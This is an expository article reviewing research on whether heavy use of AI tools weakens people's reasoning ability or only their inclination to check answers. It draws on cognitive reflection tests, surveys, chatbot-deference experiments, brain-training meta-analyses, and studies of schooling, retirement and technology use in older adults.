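In a famous puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the solver has to find the price of the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. *Low cognitive reflection predicts honesty for men but not for women* (2018) explains that a quick check rules this out, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. Many people who say 10 cents could probably do that arithmetic, but they don't check their answer.

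The puzzle comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick introduced in 2005 to measure how readily people question their first answer. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) notes that scores on it help predict performance on other reasoning tasks even after researchers allow for intelligence. That suggests the test partly measures inclination, although people also need some arithmetic to solve the puzzles, and many have seen them before.

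### How could a study tell the two apart?

Researchers could have heavy and light users of AI take two equally hard tests without AI, and pay them generously for correct answers on only one.

| Invented scores out of 100 | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Light users | 70 | 74 |
| Heavy users, if they have lost only the inclination | 50 | 73 |
| Heavy users, if they have lost only the ability | 50 | 54 |

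Real heavy users might fall somewhere in between. The reward also has to be large enough to matter, and the chance of a $5 gift card in LaCour's calculator experiment may not have been.

Time on task can also help distinguish lost ability from lost inclination. Someone who answers the bat-and-ball question in three seconds hasn't checked the answer, while someone who works on it for five minutes and still gets it wrong probably can't solve it. But people also give up quickly on problems they expect to get wrong, so the extra skipping in Liu and colleagues' experiments isn't proof of lost inclination.

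A prompt can also help distinguish inability from unwillingness. If a person finds the right answer after a researcher tells her that the obvious one is wrong, she had the ability all along. Repeated testing helps because willingness varies from day to day, so a person's best score over several sessions is a better guide to her ability than her average, once researchers allow for practice.

### Surveys of people who use AI

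The surveys that link AI use to weaker thinking mostly did none of this. Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and found that those who used AI tools more had lower critical-thinking scores. Gerlich says the measure drew on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, an established test in which people solve problems. But the eight critical-thinking questions in the paper's appendix are all self-ratings, for example of how often people compare sources or how confident they are at spotting fake news. Four of the eight are about how people treat information from AI, so someone who trusts AI will tend to score low however well she reasons about other things.

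The paper also gives inconsistent correlations between AI use and critical thinking, −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another. Gerlich's *Correction* (September 2025) replaced a table that duplicated another and stated that the conclusions were unaffected, but it left both correlations in place. The new table covers how often people do activities that need deep thought, yet its education figures match those the paper gives for critical thinking, so at least one of the two tables is probably still wrong.

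Gerlich also interviewed 50 people. One said, "The more I use AI, the less I feel the need to problem-solve", and then described this as losing the ability to think critically. The first remark describes a loss of inclination and the second a loss of ability, and people may not be able to tell which they have lost.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) summarises the results. Workers reported less critical thinking when they were more confident that the AI could do the task, and more when they were confident in their own ability to do it or to judge the AI's output. Their general trust in AI made no significant difference.

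The survey is evidence of how people work with AI, not of how they reason without it. Someone who lets AI fix the grammar in an email without studying the result closely may be making a sensible choice. Campus Technology's *Study: Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that everyone surveyed already used AI at least once a week, so the survey offers no comparison with people who don't use it.

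Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, came closer to measuring inclination. They asked 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities about their usual habits in coursework. Students whose AI use was one standard deviation higher reported 0.66 standard deviations less reflection (monitoring and questioning their own understanding), 0.41 less critical thinking and 0.21 less need to understand why things work. Students who were keen on technology and confident with computers were more prone to this pattern, and experience with AI didn't make students less prone to it.

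All three surveys relied on people's descriptions of their own thinking, which can miss real differences. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which 393 people read a set of conflicting documents and wrote an essay defending a decision. People who had AI from the start wrote worse essays than those who began without it when they had 30 minutes, but better ones when they had only 10. Yet people's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups.

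In *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave people reasoning problems, including the bat-and-ball problem. Those who agreed more strongly that AI had reduced their patience tended to solve fewer (r = −0.36). This fits a loss of inclination, but only 22 people took part. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.68 to +0.07, which includes zero, so there may be no link.

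### Does the tool make people less thoughtful, or do less thoughtful people use it more?

Researchers faced the same problem with smartphones a decade earlier. Nathaniel Barr, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues assessed the thinking style and verbal skills of 660 people for *The Brain in Your Pocket* (2015). The more analytic thinkers used their phones to search for information the least, according to PsyBlog's *Smartphone Addiction*. Use of social media and entertainment apps generally wasn't linked to cognitive ability, as the University of Waterloo's *Reliance on smartphones linked to lazy thinking* reports. So the pattern was specific to search, which can replace thinking.

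Pennycook told Techlicious that people may look up things they already know because they are "unwilling to make the effort to actually think". On this view, reluctance to think leads people to search. News headlines reversed cause and effect, and The Society Pages, a sociology site, complained about ones such as "Smartphones are Making Us Stupid". Pennycook said it was still an open question whether phones lower intelligence.

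Like the surveys of GPS users, the AI surveys measured everyone only once, so they can't rule out reverse causation. Something else might also cause both heavy use and less reflection, such as a workload that leaves little time to think. Choudhuri and colleagues modeled AI use as influencing thinking habits, but they chose that direction on theoretical grounds and acknowledge that their data show associations, not causes.

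### Accepting wrong answers from an AI

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied what people do when an AI makes a mistake. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. On most puzzles they could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

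In the first experiment, people with the chatbot consulted it on about half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they accepted its answer about 80% of the time. Many might have given the same tempting answer without it, so the table gives a fairer picture by including everyone, whether or not they consulted the chatbot.

| Puzzles answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot was right | Chatbot was wrong |
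|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people accept an AI's answer uncritically. In their study, people with a chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without one, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

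In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among people who got neither the rewards nor the feedback. They may have tried harder for the money, or they may have learned from the feedback that the chatbot made mistakes. The researchers always combined the rewards with the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

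The reward and feedback made people more accurate in every column of the table, but they didn't reduce the harm from a wrong chatbot answer. Compared with having no chatbot, a wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points in the unrewarded group and about 19 in the rewarded group. Payment may not prevent other kinds of deference either. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and researchers reward accuracy.

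Shaw and Nave also measured fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and need for cognition, which is how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Across the three experiments, people who scored higher on either were more likely to reject a wrong answer and find the right one. People who trusted AI more were less likely to do so, and trust was a stronger predictor than either trait. So ability and inclination both seem to help, although neither clearly predicted who followed the chatbot's advice in the second experiment.

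The second experiment also compared people who used the chatbot at least twice with those who used it once or never. The two groups had almost identical fluid intelligence, averaging 6.12 and 6.16 on a 13-question test. The frequent users enjoyed thinking slightly less, averaging 3.36 compared with 3.57. That would fit a difference in inclination but not in ability. However, the researchers seem to have counted every puzzle as a separate observation, which makes the difference look more certain than it is, and another of their analyses found only a non-significant trend. Someone who used a chatbot twice in an experiment also isn't necessarily a heavy user in daily life.

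None of this shows that people lost the ability to reason. They accepted the chatbot's mistakes while it was on the screen, and nobody compared their reasoning before and after months of using AI. Someone who defers to a chatbot that is usually right may be following a reasonable rule that fails when a researcher makes the chatbot give wrong answers. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

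### Why people set reminders they don't need

People also use tools when they would do better without them. In *Optimal use of reminders*, Sam Gilbert and colleagues (2020) gave people a memory task in which they could rely on memory and earn the full reward for each item, or use reminders and earn less per item.

Suppose a woman remembers 6 of 10 items alone and all 10 with reminders. If each item she remembers alone earns 10 points, she scores 60 without reminders, so she should use them only if each item then earns more than 6 points. If she uses them at 5 points an item, she scores 50, which is 10 fewer than she would have scored alone. Gilbert and colleagues calculated the point value at which each person should switch to reminders, and found that people tended to choose reminders too often even though it cost them money.

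This is a bias in people's choices, since the calculation already accounts for how good their memory is. It arose partly because people underestimated their memory, and those who underestimated it more tended to use reminders more. A wish to avoid effort also seems to contribute. In a later experiment by Chhavi Sachdeva and Gilbert (2020), paying people according to their performance reduced the bias compared with a flat fee, but didn't remove it.

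The bias was fairly stable in each person over time, but it disappeared when the researchers told people which option was likely to earn them more. A stable preference can therefore be easy to override. However, these experiments don't show that using reminders creates the preference, and people outside a laboratory rarely get such precise advice about when to trust themselves.

### Could a habit of not thinking look like atrophy?

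If someone stopped checking her first answers for years, her colleagues would see the same mistakes as if she had become unable to check them. The effect could be large. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people working without the chatbot did 22 percentage points better on a puzzle if they received the reward and feedback. In their second experiment, a 30-second time limit lowered unaided accuracy by 14 points. Neither change could have altered anyone's ability to reason in a few minutes. Most of the gaps researchers have found after taking an AI assistant away are this size or smaller, though the tasks were different.

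The same results suggest that people can quickly start thinking harder again, at least for a short time. It is less clear whether they would keep it up. Most jobs don't pay people for each correct answer or show them their mistakes immediately. People who have become overconfident after searching online may also see no reason to try harder.

A habit can also become a loss of ability if it lasts, because someone who stops working through problems stops practising the skills involved. After a month, a good reason to try might be enough to restore her performance. After ten years, she might need practice as well, because she might no longer remember how to set up the problem even when she tries hard.

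None of these studies tested long-term heavy users without AI while giving them a strong incentive to do well. If the incentive raised their scores to match those of otherwise similar light users, that would be good evidence that they had lost only the inclination to reason. If a gap remained, it would be harder to explain by a lack of effort, but researchers would still need earlier scores to show that the heavy users had ever been better.

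## Does general reasoning ability change with practice and disuse?

Suppose heavy users of AI still reasoned worse than light users when someone paid them well to try. They might have lost a few particular skills, such as setting up a maths problem, or their reasoning might have weakened in general. Cash and colleagues think that general weakening is less likely. Their argument has three steps:

1. People need practice to learn skills and to keep them, so handing the practice to AI weakens those skills.
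2. Practising a mental task makes people better at that task and similar ones, but hardly changes basic abilities such as working memory.
3. Giving up a mental task should therefore hardly change basic abilities either.

Research on how unused skills fade mostly supports the first step. The second depends on studies of brain training. The third is an inference, and Cash and colleagues write only that basic abilities "may be less likely to share this fate".

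### How psychologists measure general ability

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even ones as different as vocabulary and visual puzzles. Psychologists often describe this pattern as a hierarchy. *Mechanisms Underlying Training-Induced Cognitive Change* (von Bastian, Belleville and colleagues, 2022) describes one version, in which 69 narrow abilities belong to eight broader ones, with general intelligence at the top. Psychologists also distinguish fluid tests, such as unfamiliar puzzles that need no outside knowledge, from crystallized tests, such as vocabulary and general knowledge. An IQ score combines several tests on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

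A single test is a poor measure of an ability because people can learn tricks that work only on that test. A runner known as S.F. practised repeating strings of digits for two years. He learned to treat the digits as running times, and the longest string he could repeat grew from 7 digits to 79. His memory for strings of letters didn't improve. Anyone who had tested him only with digits would have thought he had an exceptional working memory. To show that an ability has improved or declined, researchers need several different tests of it, and the scores need to change together.

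### What brain training achieves

In a typical study of brain training, people might watch a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. After some weeks of practice, researchers test them on other tasks. Near transfer is improvement on a similar task, such as matching letters three places apart. Far transfer is improvement on something only loosely related, such as an IQ test. If training strengthened a basic ability that many tasks depend on, it should produce far transfer.

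Sala and Gobet (2019) concluded in *Cognitive training does not enhance general cognition* that practice does not improve general reasoning ability. The most complete figures come from *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, in which Sala, Aksayli and colleagues combined 14 meta-analyses covering 21,968 participants. The table gives some of their estimates of far transfer in standard deviations, as Gobet and Sala (2022) report them in *Cognitive Training*. The last column corrects for journals' tendency to publish positive results and includes only studies with an active control group, which did another activity instead of the training.

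| Training | All studies, uncorrected | Active control groups, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Exercise games, older adults | 0.15 | −0.02 |

Near transfer was real, but far transfer averaged 0.12 before correction and zero afterwards. The corrected figure for chess comes from only three samples.

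Other researchers are a little less certain. *Training Willpower* counted 16 meta-analyses of training programmes, four of which found significant far transfer. Von Bastian and colleagues mention meta-analyses that put the far transfer from working-memory training at about 0.2, and one in which practice at processing information quickly improved driving by 0.36. But they too found little convincing evidence that training increases a person's mental capacity. They think it mainly helps people use their existing capacity more efficiently, much as learning to use a lever lets someone lift a heavier object without growing more muscle.

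### Adding a little practice and removing a lot

The second step of the argument is therefore well supported, but the third doesn't follow from it. Someone who eats plenty of fruit gains nothing from extra vitamin C but would eventually get scurvy without any. Basic abilities might similarly need a certain amount of use, which most people's lives already provide.

Brain-training studies add very little to the reasoning people already do in daily life. Most programmes have 10 to 20 sessions of 20 to 60 minutes each, or 20 hours at most, while an adult is awake for about 480 hours a month. The comparison groups go on working, planning and arguing as usual, so these studies can't show what happens to people who stop.

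Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's reasoning score depends on how many hours a week she spends on demanding thought. She scores 85 with 5 hours, 98 with 20 and 100 with 40 or more. If she now does 40 hours, adding two would not raise her score and giving up two would barely lower it. The inference by Cash and colleagues would be correct for a change of that size. But giving up 35 hours would lower her score by 15 points, and nobody would have predicted that loss from brain-training studies.

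Nobody knows whether general reasoning ability depends on practice. If it does, people could need so little practice that even someone who uses AI all day gets enough from ordinary life. Retirement and schooling are closer tests than brain training, because retirement removes a lot of mental work at once and schooling adds far more practice than any training programme.

### Does school make people more intelligent?

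Cash and colleagues acknowledge that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities. They cite *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018), a meta-analysis covering 615,812 people. More intelligent children tend to stay in education longer, so comparing people with more and less education would exaggerate the effect of schooling. The meta-analysis included only studies that tried to avoid this problem in one of three ways.

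| How the studies isolated the effect of schooling | Gain per extra year (IQ points) | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Compared people with similar earlier test scores | 1.20 | 0.08 |
| Used laws that made pupils stay at school longer | 2.06 | 0.14 |
| Compared children born just before and after the cutoff for starting school | 5.23 | 0.35 |

The largest estimate needs the most caution because it comes from children who were about ten on average, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood. The gain was also larger on tests of material that schools teach, such as arithmetic (6.2 points), than on other tests (3.8 points).

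The smallest estimate has a different problem, which is that early IQ tests measure ability imperfectly. Two people with the same score may not be equally able, and the abler one is more likely to go to university. If she does better on a later test, the advantage she already had may be mistaken for an effect of university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* makes this criticism of the research on higher education, but calls the evidence on basic schooling stronger because it comes from natural experiments.

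One of these experiments took place in Norway, which raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Different areas made the change at different times, so researchers could compare young men who had to stay at school with others who could leave. Using tests that men took at 19 before military service, they estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points per extra year of schooling. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*, a study based on genetic differences, estimated a gain of 0.16 standard deviations per year, or about 2.4 points.

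### General ability or a collection of school skills?

Higher IQ scores don't necessarily mean that schooling improved general ability, because pupils also learn to concentrate, follow instructions and manage their time in a test. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* says that knowledge can improve scores even on tests of fluid intelligence by giving people better strategies. But it adds that school may demand more memory and reasoning than the alternatives to school do, and that this might strengthen the underlying abilities.

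Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found gains on fluid tests as well as crystallized ones, so pupils weren't just learning more facts. However, most of the studies looked at separate tests instead of estimating a common ability from several, so the meta-analysis couldn't settle whether general ability had improved. An earlier paper, *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, had addressed this directly, using data on 1,091 Scots who took an intelligence test at 11 and ten different tests at about 70. The scores best fitted a model in which education improved particular skills but had no effect on general ability. The study covered a single group of people, born in 1936, and education wasn't randomly assigned. But it suggests that even thousands of hours of mental work may not change general ability much, which would support Cash and colleagues.

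Research on schooling also provides some evidence about disuse. In studies of changes in schooling laws, the gain from extra schooling was no smaller among people tested around age 70 than among those tested at 18. Most of the older group had stopped doing schoolwork half a century earlier, so their gain did not depend on continuing it. But people with more schooling may keep the benefit because they get more complex jobs, in which case they never stopped practising. Children's performance on cognitive tests drops during the summer holidays, which suggests some loss over shorter periods. However, the drop could reflect specific skills getting rusty, so it is weak evidence about general ability.

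The more direct worry about a child who gives her schoolwork to AI is that she might never make some of the gains that school usually brings. Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026) calls this "cognitive stunting" and calls for ways to measure it. Cash and colleagues leave open whether offloading does more harm in early childhood. Schooling studies make the worry reasonable, but a child who uses AI still goes to school, and nobody has measured how much of the benefit she would miss.

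### Reading without school in Liberia

People who learn to read usually learn at school, so it is hard to tell whether reading or schooling changes how they think. To separate the two, the psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai people of Liberia in the 1970s. The Vai have their own script, which many learned from friends or relatives and used for letters and records. Others had learned to read Arabic by studying the Qur'an, and some had learned English at school. Scribner and Cole compared these groups with one another and with people who couldn't read, and published the results in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981).

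They gave people tests of memory, sorting and logic. For a logic problem, they might tell someone that all the houses in a certain town are made of brick and that a man named Momo has a house there, then ask what his house is made of. The person might reasonably reply that she has never been to the town. People who had been to school were better at explaining their answers from the information in the problem. Those who could read only Vai showed no general advantage over people who couldn't read.

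Vai readers did better at tasks that resembled what they did with the script. Its characters stand for syllables, which readers have to join into words. Vai readers were better at understanding speech that the researchers had broken into syllables. They also gave clearer instructions for playing a board game, perhaps because writing letters had taught them to explain things to someone who wasn't there. People who had studied the Qur'an did better at a memory task that resembled the way they had memorised its verses.

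A powerful cognitive tool had improved particular skills without improving general reasoning, which fits the findings on brain training. But most Vai readers used the script for a limited range of purposes, and people who read and write for hours every day might have gained more. The groups also differed in other ways, because the researchers had not assigned people to learn a script or go to school.

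### Why an AI assistant might differ from a calculator

Cash and colleagues' inference works best for a tool that takes over one task. A person who uses a calculator still has to plan her day, follow arguments and write letters, so her working memory still gets plenty of practice. An AI assistant can help with all of these. Time (2026) quotes Evan Risko, one of Cash's co-authors, as saying that AI is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours". In the invented example of the woman who spends 40 hours a week on demanding thought, a calculator might take over one or two of those hours, while an assistant could take over most of the rest.

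How much reasoning people give up by using AI depends partly on how they use the time it saves. If a lawyer has AI summarise her documents and spends the afternoon on a harder case, she is reasoning as much as before, but about something else. If she spends it checking more summaries, she may be reasoning less. Researchers can't distinguish these cases if they record only how often people use AI.

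*A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) raises the theoretical possibility that habitual offloading uses up cognitive reserve, which is whatever allows some people to keep thinking well despite changes in their ageing brains. The review also notes that social and economic circumstances often affect both how much people use technology and how well they do on cognitive tests.

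### Two weeks without mobile internet

A smartphone also has many uses, and researchers have tested what happens when people lose most of them. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, asked 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada to install an app that blocked the internet on their phones for two weeks. They could still call and text, and go online on a computer. A randomly chosen half had the internet blocked first, while the others used their phones as usual and then had it blocked too.

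To measure attention, the researchers used a five-minute task in which pictures of cities and mountains faded into one another. People had to press a key for each city and hold back for each mountain. Nine in ten pictures were cities. A higher score means fewer mistakes.

| Average attention score | Start | After two weeks | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked internet in the first two weeks | 2.75 | **2.91** | 2.85 |
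| Blocked internet in the last two weeks | 2.85 | 2.81 | **3.00** |

Scores rose in each group after its two weeks without mobile internet (in bold). The second group didn't improve while it waited, so practice at the task probably doesn't explain the gain. The average gain was 0.23 times the standard deviation of individual changes. Castelo and colleagues compare this gain to being ten years younger.

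The gain came even though only about a quarter of participants kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days. But many people dropped out, and those who stayed had started with better attention. Most participants had wanted to use their phones less, and they knew what the study was about. The attention task didn't rely on self-report, but they could have tried harder at it.

The participants' capacity for attention may have changed, or they may only have been in a better state for concentrating. The speed of the change suggests a temporary state, since two weeks is a short time to rebuild a basic ability. The scores after the internet came back don't settle the question. The first group's score fell from 2.91 to 2.85, about halfway back to its starting point, but the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. These participants were also still using their phones less than before the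 study.

Castelo and colleagues couldn't explain the improvement by changes in sleep, self-control, social contact or how people spent their time. They suggest that people got more practice at focusing on one thing, or that other activities became more rewarding compared with the phone. The first would be closer to a change in ability and the second to a change in inclination. Testing people on several attention tasks some months later, with a reward for doing well, would help show which it was.

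Even a lasting gain in attention would be weak evidence about cognitive offloading, because the block removed social media, videos and a constant source of distraction as well as maps and search engines. Participants also didn't take a reasoning test. The study does show that scores on a test of a basic ability can change within weeks, so a low score among heavy users of a device doesn't prove permanent damage.

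### Is reasoning one capacity or many skills?

Psychologists infer general ability from the fact that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. The tests may all draw on a shared capacity that could grow or waste away, as the argument so far has assumed. Or, as von Bastian and colleagues point out, abilities may be correlated because they developed from a common biological basis, without using the same mental processes. People with long arms also tend to have long legs, but nobody expects arm exercises to strengthen the legs. Training sometimes fails to transfer even between tasks on which people's scores are strongly correlated, which is easier to explain if the tasks use different processes.

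How well people reason also depends heavily on the subject. In one puzzle, people see four cards and must decide which to turn over to check a rule, such as "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other". Richard Griggs and James Cox (1982) found that none of their students in Florida solved a version with letters and numbers. About three quarters solved one with the same structure, in which they had to check whether people drinking beer were old enough. The students evidently couldn't apply the logic they used for a familiar rule to an unfamiliar one. Some psychologists think that people reason about permissions in a special way, which would be another reason to doubt that reasoning is a single skill.

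These findings don't rule out a shared capacity. Working memory limits how much anyone can consider at once, whatever the subject, and a person who knows a lot about law may still lose track of a long argument. The most plausible view is probably that a fairly stable capacity sets limits and many learned skills determine how well people reason within them.

If so, it is less reassuring that only skills are at risk. Someone who let AI do her planning, writing, arithmetic and analysis for ten years could get worse at all four while her working memory stayed the same. Her colleagues would probably say that she had become worse at thinking. She would also do badly on most tests of reasoning, because doing well on them takes learned strategies. Whether she had lost separate skills or working memory would matter when she tried to recover. If she had lost separate skills, practising analysis would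 bring back her analysis but not her arithmetic, though she might relearn each quickly. A weaker working memory would slow her down at everything, including tasks she had never given to AI, so her scores on those tasks would help show which she had lost.

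## Do adults and whole populations reason less well as tools take over?

Brain-training studies can't show what happens to people who give up demanding thought for years, but some larger studies come closer. They follow adults as they age, retire or take up new technology, or compare men born in different years. Almost all their data predate AI assistants, so the studies are evidence about disuse and older tools.

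### Do people who read and calculate more keep their skills?

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tests adults in literacy (understanding and using written texts) and numeracy (using maths in everyday situations). When a country tests people only once, average scores seem to fall from about the age of 30, but this doesn't show that anyone got worse, because older people had different schooling.

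In Germany, 3,263 people took literacy and numeracy tests twice, about three and a half years apart. Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues (2025), in *Age and cognitive skills*, measured how much scores changed at each age and combined these changes into a single curve for each skill. Literacy peaked at 46 and then declined slightly, while numeracy peaked at 41 and declined more.

The researchers also had data on how often 2,497 employed people did various reading and maths activities at work and at home. The half who used a skill more showed no average decline in it up to age 65, where the data end. Among the other half, decline began in the mid-thirties.

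However, heavy users were also more likely than light users to have a degree and an office job. Adjusting for occupation, education and sex roughly halved the link between use and improvement in literacy and reduced it by about a quarter in numeracy. People described their activities at the first test, so a later decline can't have caused the low use, but someone whose skills were already slipping might have cut back before then. People who drank more alcohol also kept their skills longer, but they read and calculated more too, so the alcohol was probably not the reason.

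The result also depends on a statistical correction. People who do very well on one test have often been a little lucky and tend to score lower next time, so Hanushek and colleagues adjusted each person's change according to their first score. Without this adjustment, heavy users of maths also seemed to lose numeracy after 40. The adjustment makes sense for people selected by their scores, but these groups were based on use, and luck should mostly cancel out within a large group. It in effect compares heavy and light users with the same first score. As in the research on higher education, the heavy user may have been abler all along and had a bad day on the first test. The real difference between the groups may therefore be smaller than the published one.

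One of the six maths activities was using a calculator, so an accountant who does all her sums on a spreadsheet could count as a heavy user of maths. The study measured how often people dealt with numbers, with or without a tool. It gives some reason to think that people lose skill when they stop dealing with texts and numbers, but it can't show whether people who carry on with a tool's help lose skill too.

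### A higher score or a slower decline?

The psychologist Timothy Salthouse reviewed the evidence for "use it or lose it" in 2006 and called the idea "more of an optimistic hope than an empirical reality". As Rohwedder and Willis summarise his argument in *Mental Retirement* (2009), many studies had found that mentally active people scored higher, but not that they declined more slowly.

Suppose people who do crosswords average 110 on a test at age 50 and 100 at age 70, while people who don't average 100 and 90. The crossword group is ahead at both ages, but both groups lose 10 points. A researcher who tested only the 70-year-olds might conclude that crosswords had protected them from decline. Salthouse also found little evidence that experts, such as strong chess players, aged more slowly than amateurs.

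The German study partly addresses this objection because it measured change. But three and a half years is a short time in which to detect a difference in ageing, and the tests measured learned skills more than basic abilities.

### Does retirement damage memory?

Retirement can suddenly remove 40 hours of mental work a week. But comparing retired people with workers would be misleading, because people whose memory is failing may retire early. Rohwedder and Willis tried to avoid this problem by comparing countries with different pension ages. People often retire when they become eligible for a pension, and governments are unlikely to have set that age according to how well their citizens remember words. If people in countries with early pensions remember less, retirement could therefore be the cause.

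Rohwedder and Willis used surveys from 2004 in which people heard ten nouns, recalled as many as they could, and tried again about five minutes later. The maximum score was 20, and people aged 60 to 64 averaged just under 10. Rohwedder and Willis estimated that not working lowered the score by 4.7 words, or about 1.4 standard deviations. They suggested that retired people may have less to think about, and that people who expect to retire soon may stop learning new things at work.

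The estimated effect of retirement on memory is suspiciously large. Rohwedder and Willis cite research suggesting that people lose about 0.8 standard deviations of fluid intelligence between the ages of 20 and 60. If the estimate is right, a few years of retirement harm memory more than four decades of ageing harm fluid reasoning.

Sato, Noguchi and Inoue (2025) also used pension ages and the same kind of word test in *Heterogeneity in the association between retirement and cognitive function*, but got the opposite result.

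| | Rohwedder and Willis | Sato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 13 countries, 2004 | 19 countries, 2014–2019 |
| People | Aged 60–64, including some who had never worked | Aged 50–80, all working at the start |
| Estimated effect of retirement on words recalled | −4.7 | +1.3 |

Schooling may explain much of the disagreement. Bingley and Martinello (2013), in *Mental retirement and schooling*, found that pension ages varied with years of schooling across countries and between the sexes. Schooling also affects memory in old age, so ignoring it makes retirement look more harmful than it is. Sato and colleagues adjusted for people's education, health and earlier memory scores.

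The two studies also covered different stages of retirement. Sato and colleagues tested people within a few years of retiring, when relief from stress and more time for exercise might help. Many people in the earlier study had been out of work for longer, so a short-term benefit could still be followed by a loss.

Pension ages are an imperfect way to study the effects of working less, because a pension also brings money. *Effects of pension eligibility expansion on men's memory decline and dementia probability* found that men in rural South Africa who became eligible up to five years earlier had slower memory decline, but the income could explain this rather than working less.

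Studies that follow the same people over time don't settle the question either. Zulka, Hansson and Hassing (2019) reviewed 20 of them in *REVIEW ON THE COMPLEX RELATION BETWEEN RETIREMENT AND COGNITION* and found no clear pattern. If retiring reliably caused a large loss of basic ability, the loss should be easier to find. But retired people still plan, read and argue, so retirement is a weaker test of disuse than it first appears. In addition, word recall tests memory, and someone could get worse at it without reasoning less well.

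### Do phones and computers protect older people from dementia?

*Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?* (Benge and Scullin, 2026) summarises Benge and Scullin's 2025 meta-analysis of 57 studies, which covered 411,430 people aged 50 or over. Those who used computers, smartphones or the internet were less likely to have cognitive impairment, and none of the studies linked technology to a higher risk of dementia. These findings do not support the fear of "digital dementia", the idea that a lifetime of using digital technology damages the mind. The studies that followed people over time lasted 6.2 years on average.

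Baylor University's *Digital Dementia* (2025) describes the difference as a 58% lower risk. That overstates it, because the figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.42, which HealthDay's *Digital technology linked to lower rates of cognitive decline in adults* (2025) also reports. Odds compare the number of people who are impaired with the number who aren't. If 20% of non-users were impaired, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 0.42 gives about 0.105 for users, so about 9.5% of them would be impaired, a risk about 52% lower. Studies that tracked when people became impaired found a smaller difference, with a rate about 26% lower among users.

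The technology may have helped. Scullin argues that people who first used computers in middle age found them hard to learn, and that the effort of learning them exercised their minds. Phones and computers also help people stay in touch with family and friends.

Another possibility is that reminders, navigation apps and online banking keep people independent as their memory declines. Doctors diagnose dementia partly by whether someone can still manage daily life, so a phone could delay the diagnosis by improving what people can do with its help, without slowing the decline in what they can do unaided. Delayed diagnosis can't explain the whole pattern, because about three quarters of the studies used cognitive tests instead of diagnoses.

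Early cognitive decline may also make people give up technology, as Scientific American's *Tech Use Isn't Driving Dementia in Older Adults* points out. An American study, *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, found that people who stopped shopping online lost memory faster, while those who started banking online declined more slowly in orientation, such as knowing the date. The changes in technology use could be a cause of these differences or a result of them. People who are becoming confused may stop shopping online because they keep making mistakes, and those whose minds are still sharp may feel able to try a banking app.

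Education and money could produce the same pattern, since better-educated and richer people are more likely to own a computer and less likely to develop dementia. The link remained when researchers adjusted for such differences, but Benge and Scullin found that only 15 of the studies adjusted for socioeconomic status and 22 for health.

The meta-analysis is good evidence against the claim that ordinary use of technology has caused widespread dementia in this generation. It is weaker evidence about cognitive offloading, because it mostly compared people who used devices with people who didn't, regardless of what they used them for. Someone who emails her grandchildren and someone who looks up everything he used to remember would both count as users. The people studied had also learned to read maps, do sums and write letters before they owned a computer, so it provides little evidence about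 never-skilling in people who grow up with one.

### Why did IQ scores stop rising?

Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. More recently, the trend has reversed in several countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* mentions a review that found declines in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012.

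Norway has some of the best data because nearly all young men took the same kind of test before military service. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg studied men born between 1962 and 1991. Average scores rose across birth years up to 1975 and fell after that.

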